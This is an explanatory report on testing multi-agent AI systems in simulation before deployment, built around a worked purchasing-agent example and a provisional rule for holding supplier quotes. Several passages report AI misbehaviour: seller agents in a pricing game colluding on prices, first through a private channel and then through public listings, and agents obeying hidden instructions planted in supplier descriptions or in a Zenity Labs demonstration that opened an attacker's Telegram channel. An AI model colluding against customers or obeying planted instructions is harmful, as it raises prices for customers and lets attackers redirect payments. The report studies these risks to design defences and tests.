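- Each design fails as often on a given type of case in the deployment as in the simulation. This can be false when cases affect one another. If complex orders use up a shared budget or delay later orders, design A may fail on more than 20% of them when they make up most of the work. The engineers should then classify whole weeks instead of single orders.
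- The types capture the difference that matters. Say the engineers sort orders by the length of the request because they cannot measure complexity. In the simulation, nine long requests in ten are complex, so design A fails on 18.2% of them. At the company, staff also write long emails about simple orders, only half of the long requests are complex, and design A fails on 11%.
- The design does not change the mix. If a strict checker leads staff to split complex requests into simple ones, last year's orders give the wrong weights. The engineers need the mix that arises once the design is in use. For the same reason, they should sort cases by features that exist before the agents start, such as the number of parts requested, and not by the number of messages the agents exchange.
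- The simulation includes every type of case that the deployment will bring. If it leaves out a type that makes up 10% of the company's orders, the engineers can still work out how much that could matter. With the other 90% divided as before, design B stays ahead unless it fails on the missing type at least 77 percentage points more often than design A.

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer listing threats to validity, which looks prudent, to stating the assumptions under which a result would carry over, which invites criticism. They propose drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every point where the two settings might work differently. Leaving a point unmarked amounts to assuming that the settings work the same way there, and if every point is marked, nothing carries over. The purchasing engineers would mark how suppliers word their quotes and how the budget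 updates. If they leave the suppliers' delivery times unmarked, a buyer who knows that real suppliers are often late can object to that omission.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest a simpler adjustment, which is to multiply the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in deployment. With a factor of 3, a team that fails in 2% of simulated runs has an estimated failure rate of 6% in deployment. The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and larger for a model of a complex one.

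The method is quick and usually errs on the side of caution, but it doesn't work in some common situations. A team with no failures in 300 runs has an estimated failure rate of zero, whatever the factor. A team that fails in 30% of runs has an estimated rate of 120% when n is 4. Applying the same factor to both designs also keeps their ranking from the simulation. In the example above, design A needed a factor of 2.6 and design B a factor of 1, so no single factor would have shown that B was better.

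When a simulation produces no failures, engineers can apply the factor to the upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate of zero. No failures in 300 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, so a factor of 5 gives 5%. To keep the result below 100%, engineers can multiply the odds of failure instead of the rate. A rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying those by 4 gives 12 to 7, or a rate of about 63%. Neither change helps with ranking designs. A design with fewer runs may have a higher upper bound only because the engineers know less about it. They would do better to reweight by type of case first, then use a factor for the differences that remain.

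A value of n needs evidence too, and the best evidence is a record of how earlier systems did in simulation and then in deployment. Suppose a company has deployed five agent systems whose failure rates in use were 0.8, 1.3, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.0 times the simulated rates. If the next system is comparable to these, there is a one in six chance that its ratio will exceed 4.0, the highest on record. To reduce the chance of exceeding the highest recorded ratio to one in twenty, the company would need a record of 19 systems, which few companies have. Without such a record, n is a judgement, and engineers should label it as one.

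Even one system may need several correction factors, depending on task difficulty. Based on figures from Seshadri and colleagues' customer-service study, the agent failed 1.5 times as often with people as with simulated customers on moderate tasks, but 0.7 times as often on the hardest.

Using one factor for both designs also means assuming that the ratio between their failure rates is the same everywhere. According to *Transporting*, an introduction to the subject, epidemiologists have often made this assumption when carrying a treatment's effect over to a new population. In the purchasing example, the checker cut overspending from 18% of runs to 8%, a ratio of 0.44. If the company's team would overspend in only 5% of runs without a checker, the same ratio gives 2.2% with one. That is a reduction of 2.8 points, but the checker needs a reduction of five points to cover its cost. On this assumption,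 it pays for itself only if the team would otherwise overspend in at least 9% of runs.

### How robotics researchers measure agreement

Engineers can also measure how well a simulation ranks designs. Robotics researchers do this by running the same control programs, called policies, in simulation and on real robots. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a set of simulated environments called SIMPLER for this purpose. They wanted policies that did better on real robots to also do better in simulation, and did not aim to reproduce a robot's behaviour exactly.

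The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. Li and colleagues identify two drawbacks. The correlation can be low even though the simulation ranks every policy correctly, because the relation is curved. And if all the policies are about equally good, small random differences in the real results can change it drastically. A rank correlation such as Spearman's, which uses only the order, avoids the first drawback but treats all mistakes in the order alike, however large the real gap between the policies. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies,

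violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulation puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

where R is the real success rate. The MMRV is the average, over all policies, of each policy's largest violation. It is 0 when the order is entirely right. The invented figures below show how it differs from a rank correlation.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C | Design D | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
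| Real success rate | 90% | 88% | 80% | 60% | | |
| Simulation 1 | 85% | 87% | 78% | 62% | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Simulation 2 | 91% | 86% | 65% | 72% | 0.8 | 0.10 |

Each simulation ranks one pair of neighbouring designs in the wrong order. Simulation 1 swaps two designs that are 2 points apart, while Simulation 2 swaps two that are 20 points apart, so its MMRV is ten times as high. But a company that wants only the best design would do better with Simulation 2, which correctly ranks design A first. If it relied on Simulation 1, it would choose a design that is 2 points worse.

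None of these measures detects an error in the overall level. A simulation that adds 20 percentage points to every design's success rate still has a perfect correlation and an MMRV of 0. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias error, which is the average of the simulated rate minus the real one.

Pooling different tasks can also hide ranking errors. Suppose design A's true success rates are 92% on easy tasks and 22% on hard ones, design B's are 88% and 18%, and the simulation swaps the two designs' figures. The correlation between the four simulated and true rates is 0.99 because the simulation reproduces the large gap between easy and hard tasks, but it ranks the wrong design first on both. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, and adds a rank violation measure for each task to catch such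 errors.

Simulators have so far matched reality well in some tests and poorly in others. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that a simulator based on a video-generating model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy in ordinary scenes. SIMPLER agreed strongly with reality in Li and colleagues' own tests on two kinds of robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) retested SIMPLER with five newer policies on another robot and found an average rank correlation of only 0.40. The study's other two simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, averaged 0.575 and 0.70. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its correlation was zero when they changed the lighting and other visual conditions. So a simulator that agreed with reality in earlier tests may not do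 so on new tasks.

These figures are also uncertain. The researchers made five real attempts for each combination of policy, task and type of change, and with only five policies, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Of the changes tested on real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by a new layout. REALM reproduced this pattern, while VLA-Arena exaggerated the effect of layout. The simulators that came closer to the real pattern of failures also ranked the policies better, but three simulators are too few to show that this holds generally.

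### The paired data a deployer would need

To measure agreement in the same way, a deployer needs to test several designs on the same cases in simulation and in real use, with the same outcome measure. The two customer-service studies do not provide this because each tested a single agent. Two designs are too few because a random guess would rank them correctly half the time, compared with one time in 24 for four designs. Including a very poor design raises the correlation without making the simulation any better at separating the good ones.

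The purchasing company could collect such data by having each version of the team draft orders for real requests and having a buyer review them before they are sent. Reid and colleagues warn that the closer supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear when people supervise less closely, so pilot results also need evidence that they carry over to deployment.

Paired data can also correct a simulated failure rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a large set of simulated results with a small set of paired simulated and real results. Suppose the purchasing team fails on 6% of 10,000 simulated orders. On 200 further orders, each handled both in simulation and in reality, it fails on 5% in simulation and 9% in reality. Adding the four-point difference to the 6% gives an estimated real failure rate of 10%.

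Suppose that eight of the 200 orders fail in both simulation and reality, ten fail only in reality, and two fail only in simulation. The 95% interval for the real failure rate is then roughly 7% to 13%, compared with 5% to 13% from the 200 real results alone. The simulation adds little precision here because it predicted fewer than half of the real failures. If it had predicted most of them, the company would need far fewer real trials.

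### The dispute over what simulations may claim

Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" for multi-agent systems. They reason that an agent's decisions depend on everything that has happened so far, including messages from other agents, and that there are too many possible histories to test with separate prompts. A simulation lets engineers watch errors spread without harming anyone.

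In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that language models tend to act like an average person and leave out much of the variety among people. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 agents favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people do. Of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 compared agents with people in some way. Nine of those checked variation as well as the average, and most of the nine found less variation among the agents. Wu and colleagues recommend that when variation is too low, researchers limit their claims to qualitative patterns in the group, such as prices converging, and avoid exact percentages or stories about individuals.

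Li and Tao go further and argue that societies of agents are not yet sufficient evidence for science or policy, even if each agent resembles a person well. Group outcomes also depend on who learns what, who acts when, and which rules apply. For example, if builders announce a new regulation in every agent's prompt, all the agents learn of it at once, whereas many real people would not have heard. Li and Tao argue that leaving such mechanisms unspecified only moves the assumptions about them into prompts and schedules, where they are harder to inspect. This is their reply to the objection that spelling out the mechanisms brings back the rigid assumptions of older models.

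The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Reid and colleagues are writing about companies that test the agents they will deploy, while the critics are writing about agents that stand in for people. Reid and colleagues also say that testing before deployment cannot give confident assurance alone. The positions conflict when a company tests its agents on simulated people and uses the percentage it gets, perhaps with a safety factor, as a forecast.

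The critics have the better argument on that point, because failures often come from unusual cases. Suppose real suppliers take 20 days to deliver on average, with a standard deviation of 4 days, and production stops if a part takes more than 25 days. If delivery times follow a normal distribution, about 11% of orders stop production. With simulated suppliers that have the same average but a standard deviation of 1 day, only about one in 3.5 million orders would. Multiplying the simulated rate by 100 would still leave it far below the real one.

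Even claims limited to qualitative patterns can fail to carry over to a deployment. Wu and colleagues themselves describe studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether agents cooperate. In one, agents kept cooperating with partners who often betrayed them. In another, agents never forgave a single betrayal, and in a third, most models used up a shared resource. A company that read only one of these studies could be wrong about how its own agents would behave.

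The critics' caution also has a drawback when a company has to choose a design anyway, because without a simulation it would have to rely on opinion or experiment on real suppliers. A company can reasonably use simulations to find faults and narrow the choice of designs, and treat a simulated percentage as a forecast only when paired data support it. Public policy decisions need stronger evidence because a government can't undo a law as easily as a company can withdraw a faulty purchasing agent.

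### Evidence for each kind of finding

The evidence a deployer needs depends on whether the finding is that something can happen, that one design does better than another, or that a failure occurs at a certain rate.

| Finding | Purchasing example | What has to carry over | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | Agents split an order to stay under an approval limit | The agents' model, instructions and tools, and a situation that prompts the behaviour | The planned configuration, and signs that the situation arises at the company |
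| One design does better | The checker reduces overspending | The mechanism, its supporting factors, and a mix of cases that does not reverse the order | An inspection of each factor, results by type of case, the company's own mix and, ideally, paired results for several designs |
| A rate | The team overspends in 8% of runs | Everything that affects how often the team fails, including rare cases | Paired results for the chosen design, with a confidence interval |

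A finding that something can happen needs the least evidence to carry over to a deployment, though it no longer applies if the company changes the model or removes the tool involved. A test that found no failures needs the same evidence as a finding about how often something happens.

Rates take the longest to confirm. The purchasing company wants to know whether its team would overspend in more than 9% of runs without a checker. If the true rate is 18%, a pilot of 100 runs would typically give an interval of about 12% to 27%, which is enough to decide because all of it is above 9%. But if each run covers a week of orders, the pilot would take almost two years at one factory, or ten weeks at ten factories.

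## Writing, testing and revising a design rule

The sixth premise is that evidence shows the recommended action helps and its drawbacks are acceptable. Demonstrating a failure does not provide this evidence, because a failure can have several causes and the action may remove only one of them.

In Anthropic's pricing game, where all the sellers paid the same wholesale price, the agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices. One wrote in the first round that a price war would only cut everyone's margin. The obvious rule, to stop competing agents from messaging each other, was not enough, because without direct channels they still matched prices through the public listings. Sellers can communicate by posting prices and responding to their rivals' prices, as pricing software at German petrol stations may have done.

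Closing the channel may have helped even though the sellers' prices matched, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical, though much lower, prices if they competed fully. To judge the rule, a deployer needs to compare the margin over the wholesale price with and without the channel. If closing it cut the margin from 50% to 20%, the rule would be worth having. It would still need a supplement, such as publishing prices with a delay, which would have to be tested separately.

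### A bias towards the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports another failure that seems to have easy remedies. In its simulated market, some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. A buying agent searches a directory, writes to some of the businesses it finds, receives offers listing items and prices, and pays for one.

The customers and businesses are invented. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A market has either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items, such as empanadas, and one or two features, such as free parking. Only some of the businesses that sell the right items also have the right features, and the buying agent has to ask to find out which.

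The researchers measured how much each customer gained from a purchase:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items, so a meal that costs $20 on average has a value of $40. An agent that pays $18 at a restaurant with everything the customer wants gains $40 − $18 = $22. If it pays $15 at a restaurant without the parking the customer asked for, the result is $0 − $15 = −$15. Consumer welfare is the sum of these figures over all purchases.

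Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and compared the agents' purchases with those made by simple policies and with the best possible purchases. When agents received the three best matches for each request, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. When agents had to search for themselves, most of the commercial models still did better than a policy that ignored features and bought from the cheapest business with the right items.

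The agents were much worse at comparing offers that arrived at different times. They took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when it hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The order of the search results mattered less. When three identical businesses swapped positions, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B favoured whichever came third.

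The ratio measures what a business gains by being quick, not what the customer loses. If all the offers are equally good, an agent that takes the first one saves time and loses nothing. The bias is harmful only when a better offer arrives later.

The experiments with longer search results are indirect evidence that customers do lose. When agents received 100 results instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with long lists write to more unsuitable businesses, receive more poor offers early on, and accept one of them. This is plausible, but a preference for first offers can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o had one of the strongest preferences and its customers lost the least from long lists. The researchers also suggest that some models are better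 at guessing which businesses to write to, which could explain the difference.

### Three candidate rules

The finding suggests three rules for a purchasing team that asks suppliers for quotes: collect all the offers before choosing, shuffle the order in which the agent sees them, or keep the list of suppliers short. Of these, Bansal and colleagues tested only the length of the list.

Agents may prefer the first offer because they pay before any other arrives, in which case making them wait to collect several offers should lead to better choices. But if they see all the offers and still favour the one they read first, waiting will change nothing. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because some models never waited for a second offer.

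Shuffling the offers would make the market fairer to slow suppliers without helping the buyer. Suppose an agent with three offers chooses the first offer 90% of the time, the second 7% and the third 3%. After shuffling, each supplier is equally likely to be in each position, so each wins (90 + 7 + 3) / 3 ≈ 33% of the orders, including the supplier with the best offer. Shuffling also has no effect if the agent pays before the second offer arrives.

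A short list raised consumer welfare in the simulation, but this does not show that agents compared offers better. The short list may only have made the first offer more likely to be decent. It also leaves more of the choice to the search program, which may rank the best supplier too low to make the list.

### The missing test

The purchasing engineers can test all this in Magentic Marketplace, because Microsoft has published the code and the market accepts other kinds of goods. In each run, one agent has one order to fill and three suppliers to choose from. The engineers randomize the sequence of the suppliers' replies, so the best offer (the cheapest that meets every requirement) arrives first in a third of the runs. They mainly measure the share of runs in which the agent takes the best offer. An agent that always takes the first offer or chooses at random will score 33%.

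The table lists five versions to compare and gives the expected score of a strongly biased agent under each explanation of the bias.

| Version | If the agent pays before it can compare | If the agent compares but favours the first offer it reads |
|---|---|---|
| No change (the baseline) | 33% | 33% |
| Instructions tell the agent to wait for all offers | Higher, if the agent obeys | 33% |
| Software holds the offers and shows them together, in order of arrival | Much higher | 33% |
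| Software holds the offers and shuffles them | Much higher | 33%, but quick suppliers lose their advantage |
| Software holds the offers and a simple program picks the cheapest suitable one | Near 100% | Near 100% |

The last version tests whether this step needs an agent. The program works only if suppliers state every requirement in a fixed format, and some may refuse.

The number of runs depends on how large an improvement the company needs. Suppose taking the best offer instead of another saves €60 on average, and holding offers costs €6 per order in delay and computing. Holding offers then pays for itself if it raises the share of orders that get the best offer by at least 6/60, or ten percentage points. Detecting a rise from 33% to 43% takes about 366 runs per version, so 400 would be reasonable. If the share then rose from 33% to 80%, the 95% interval for the increase would be 41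 to 53 points, far above the ten the company needs. The engineers should divide the runs among several wordings of the instructions, in case the result depends on one of them.

They should also measure side effects, including how much later the orders go out, how many offers lapse while the agent waits, and how much more text it processes. Some of that text may be hostile. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put false claims or hidden instructions in their descriptions, and agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the instructions. An agent that reads every supplier's offer is more likely to encounter such text, so one of the test suppliers should include some in its offer.

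A single purchase cannot show how suppliers adapt, so the engineers need some longer runs with repeated orders. Once speed no longer wins orders, suppliers may compete harder on price. But if they can see each other's quotes, they may match prices, as the sellers in the pricing game did.

The models in the original study date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model may wait for more offers without any help. The engineers should therefore run the baseline version on the model they plan to use before they build anything.

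### A finished rule

A company that does not want to wait for the results before changing its agents can adopt a provisional rule, as long as the rule records what nobody has tested yet.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Hold all quotes until every supplier has replied or the deadline has passed, then show them to the purchasing agent together, in random order. Set the deadline at the time by which nine in ten suppliers usually reply. |
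| Intended outcome | The agent takes the best offer more often. |
| Scope conditions | The agent asks at least two suppliers to quote for the same goods and can pay without a person's approval. Quotes stay valid until the deadline. The company controls the software that receives them. Suppliers cannot see each other's quotes. |
| Mechanism | An agent that can pay at once often takes the first acceptable offer. It cannot do so if all the offers reach it together. |
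| Strength of evidence | For the failure: consistent results across models in one simulated market. For the remedy: reasoning only, until the engineers have run the test. |
| Cost | About €6 per order, mostly from delay. |
| Warning sign | The quote at the top of the list wins much more often than chance would predict. |
| Expiry | Any change of model, instructions, tools or suppliers' methods, and six months in any case, unless a new test supports the rule. |

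The rule includes shuffling mainly because the warning sign depends on it. When three quotes are shuffled, the best one is at the top a third of the time, so an agent that compares them properly will choose the top quote in about 33% of orders. Over 300 orders, chance would rarely push this above 39%. A rate of 60% would mean that the agent still favours whatever it reads first, and that the stated mechanism is wrong or incomplete.

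The six-month limit is based on a judgement about how quickly models and suppliers change. It is meant to make someone review the rule even if nobody has noticed a change.

### Who can carry out a rule

One scope condition is that the company controls the software that receives the quotes, which it may not. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by who can act. The tier depends on the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. The Gradient Institute prepared the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

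| Tier | Who governs the agents | What the purchasing company can do about quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Hold and shuffle the quotes, and change any agent involved |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, under rules they have agreed or a marketplace has set | Hold the quotes it receives, but rely on the marketplace to keep them secret from other suppliers |
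| Open environment | No common authority | Restrict its own agent, or deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards |

A company can move to another tier without noticing. If a supplier's sales staff answer its requests for quotes, every agent in the system is its own. Once the supplier has an agent answer instead, the system includes an agent the company does not govern, and Reid and colleagues warn deployers not to keep treating such a system as singular. The second option in the table is still hard to use in open environments. It needs infrastructure such as identity registers and reputation systems, which is not widely established, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' own summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026).

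The tiers matter most for rules that a deployer has no incentive to follow. For example, a company profits when its agents keep prices high, while its customers pay more. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues therefore recommends that a marketplace's terms require every seller to monitor its agents, and that the marketplace itself watch for synchronised price changes and suspend the agents involved.

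These controls also need testing. The report suggests limiting agents to messages in a fixed format, which leaves them fewer ways to collude openly. But this would not prevent collusion through prices, as in the pricing game, because a price on a public listing already has a fixed format. Monitoring for synchronised changes can raise false alarms, because honest sellers also raise their prices together when their costs rise. A marketplace could simulate sellers that collude and sellers that face the same increase in costs, and count how often the alarm goes off in each case.

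A rule that requires human approval works only if people have time to carry it out. Suppose 240 orders a day need approval and a proper check takes five minutes. That is 20 hours of work, so one approver working eight hours has only two minutes per order. A test in which an agent did the checking would not reveal how this time pressure affects a human approver. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewer catches. If an approver catches 18 of 20 planted errors on a quiet day and 9 of 20 on a busy one, the company needs more approvers or fewer orders that require approval.

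### When to test again

Numbers are usually the first part of a rule to become outdated. A threshold often marks the point where a benefit and a drawback balance, so it moves when either changes, even if the mechanism stays the same. One example is the 45% success rate above which Kim and colleagues found little benefit from extra agents. Another would be a maximum length for the list of suppliers. In the same simulated market, going from three search results to 100 hardly mattered for GPT-4o, but Sonnet 4's customers lost most of their gains.

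The rule about quotes also has such a threshold. Let s be the share of orders in which the agent would take the best offer without the hold. Since the hold cannot raise this share above 100%, the most it can save per order is

€60 × (1 − s)

This is about €40 when s is 33%, and it falls to €6, the cost of the hold, when s is 90%. A new model could push s past 90% on the day the company installs it. The mechanism will last longer, because no model can compare offers it has not received.

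The formula also lets the engineers check whether the rule is still needed by testing only the version without the hold. If the new model takes the best offer in 190 of 200 runs, the 95% interval is 91% to 97%, and the company can drop the rule.

Four kinds of change should trigger a new test.

| Change | Why it matters | Smallest useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model may compare offers well unaided, or may be easier to manipulate | 200 runs without the hold, and some with a manipulative supplier |
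| Instructions | A line such as "order as quickly as possible" may strengthen the bias | The old and new wording on the same orders |
| Tools | A new tool may let the agent get round the hold | An attempt to make the agent pay before the deadline |
| Partners | Suppliers' agents may reply within seconds, haggle differently or match each other's prices | A comparison of recent quotes with older ones, then new simulated suppliers |

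Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration of the risk from tools, in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker over Telegram. A supplier who used this method to move a purchasing agent to another channel could make a deal before the buyer's software had collected the other quotes.

Changes in the company's partners are the easiest to miss because the company doesn't make them, but reply times can reveal them. If a supplier that used to take a day now answers in ten seconds, it has probably automated its sales, and the engineers should check whether their simulated suppliers still resemble it.

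### From simulation to wider use

In their 2025 report on risk analysis, Reid and colleagues describe four stages of testing: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated test environment (a sandbox), a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage exposes the organisation to more harm than the one before. When the results of one stage disagree with earlier results, engineers should find out why before they go on. The table applies this process to the rule about quotes.

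| Stage | What the engineers do | Result that permits the next step | Result that sends them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Compare the five versions, with 400 runs each | The hold raises the share of best offers by more than ten points, and so does the lower end of the interval | The gain is smaller, or disappears when they reword the instructions |
| Sandbox | Connect the agents to a copy of the ordering system and introduce faults | No order goes out before the deadline, and none gets stuck after it | An agent pays early, or waits for a supplier that never replies |
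| Pilot | Hold the quotes for a random half of 800 real orders | The hold saves more than it costs, and no part arrives late because of it | The savings are too small, or production has to wait |
| Wider use | Hold the quotes for all but a random 5% of orders | The savings continue | The 5% do as well as the rest, or the top quote wins too often |

The sandbox is for testing faults that a simple simulation leaves out. The 2026 report recommends introducing them by, for instance, delaying responses, corrupting messages or switching off a service. For the purchasing team, the faults could include a quote with no price and a supplier that withdraws its offer an hour before the deadline.

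Before the pilot, the engineers can use the company's email to check how often the best offer arrives first. In their simulation, they had made this happen in a third of the runs. If the company's quickest suppliers are usually also its cheapest, the bias does little harm. Suppose that the first reply was the best offer in 85% of last year's orders. An agent that always takes the first offer would then miss the best one in only 15% of orders, and the hold could save at most €60 × 0.15 = €9 per order. That is only slightly more than the hold costs, so the company might prefer a simpler system.

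The pilot is possible because quotes keep arriving after the agent places an order, so the engineers can see which ones it missed by not waiting. Unlike in *Project Vend*, they can also compare orders with and without the hold, applying it to only some orders at the same factory in the same week so that a change in prices affects both groups equally.

A successful pilot can miss rare failures. If the hold causes no late deliveries in 400 orders, it could still cause them in up to about 0.7% of orders. In wider use, that could be dozens of late parts a year, so the engineers need to keep counting them and have a quick way to switch the hold off. Exempting a random 5% of orders from the hold costs the company a little money each time the agent takes a worse offer, but it gives the engineers a continuous comparison, so if prices rise they can tell whether the rule has stopped working or the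 market has changed.

The engineers can also raise the stakes gradually, for example by starting with orders below €500. The 2026 report mentions assessing general-purpose agents this way, as an employer would an apprentice, but warns that an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held accountable for its mistakes. The company should therefore make a named person responsible for the agents' orders at each stage.

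### Evacuation plans that a simulation helped to change

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes officials who changed their procedures after working with a simulation. From May 2024 to August 2025, the researchers worked with five members of a university's emergency preparedness team, who had not committed to using the results.

In the first simulation, 100 agents played students reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The officials doubted its practical value because they had no access to private conversations from past emergencies to compare it with. The researchers therefore turned to evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which they could watch. They showed the officials a simple version with 500 agents, and the officials pointed out that it lacked aisles, volunteer coordinators and people with disabilities. The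 next version added all of these and had 3,000 agents, and the team used recordings of it to train coordinators for the May 2025 ceremony.

At the ceremony, the researchers discovered they had left families out of the simulation. More than half of the crowd were relatives or friends, and the worst congestion occurred where students went to find them. The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families. In a simulated ceremony without an emergency, the agents took about 20 minutes to leave, as the real crowd had. One official said this gave the team "baseline trust", and the officials were then willing to use the simulation to explore emergencies.

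The researchers then tested possible remedies, as the sixth premise requires, by measuring how long 80% of the agents took to leave. Moving the coordinators, one of the officials' first ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner reduced the time by 23.0% in severe weather. It also helped in a bomb threat, unless the threat was near that exit. A design rule would include that exception as a scope condition. An official suggested a different exit, behind the stage, but it did less well in the simulation, and the team dropped the idea.

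The officials adopted two other proposals, which the team could carry out itself. They revised the coordinators' training so that, when a threat affects one part of the stadium, coordinators guide distant groups as well as those nearby. They also introduced different procedures for different kinds of emergency, although the local police take charge in a bomb threat. The northwest exit proposal had the clearest measured benefit, but it took longer because it had to go through the formal feasibility review that the university requires for changes to infrastructure.

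The officials' trust does not prove that the simulation is accurate. The researchers had revised it after watching the ceremony in May, so its agreement with that ceremony is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of the next one would be. People leaving a celebration may also behave differently from people fleeing a bomb. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed no real emergency and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. They suggest first checking whether the training changes what coordinators do in drills.

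The simulated crowd also differs from a company's purchasing agents. GPT-4.1 made the crowd's decisions and wrote its messages, while a program with fixed rules moved the agents through the stadium. These agents stood in for students and parents, so a newer model would not necessarily make the simulation more accurate. The company will deploy the same agents it tests, and it can try its rule on real orders within weeks, whereas the university cannot stage a real emergency.

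The company could still copy the way the officials improved the simulation. The officials had not mentioned families or disabled people in the early interviews, but noticed the omission as soon as they watched a version without them. The company's buyers might likewise notice what is wrong with the simulated suppliers if the engineers show them a few runs before the pilot.
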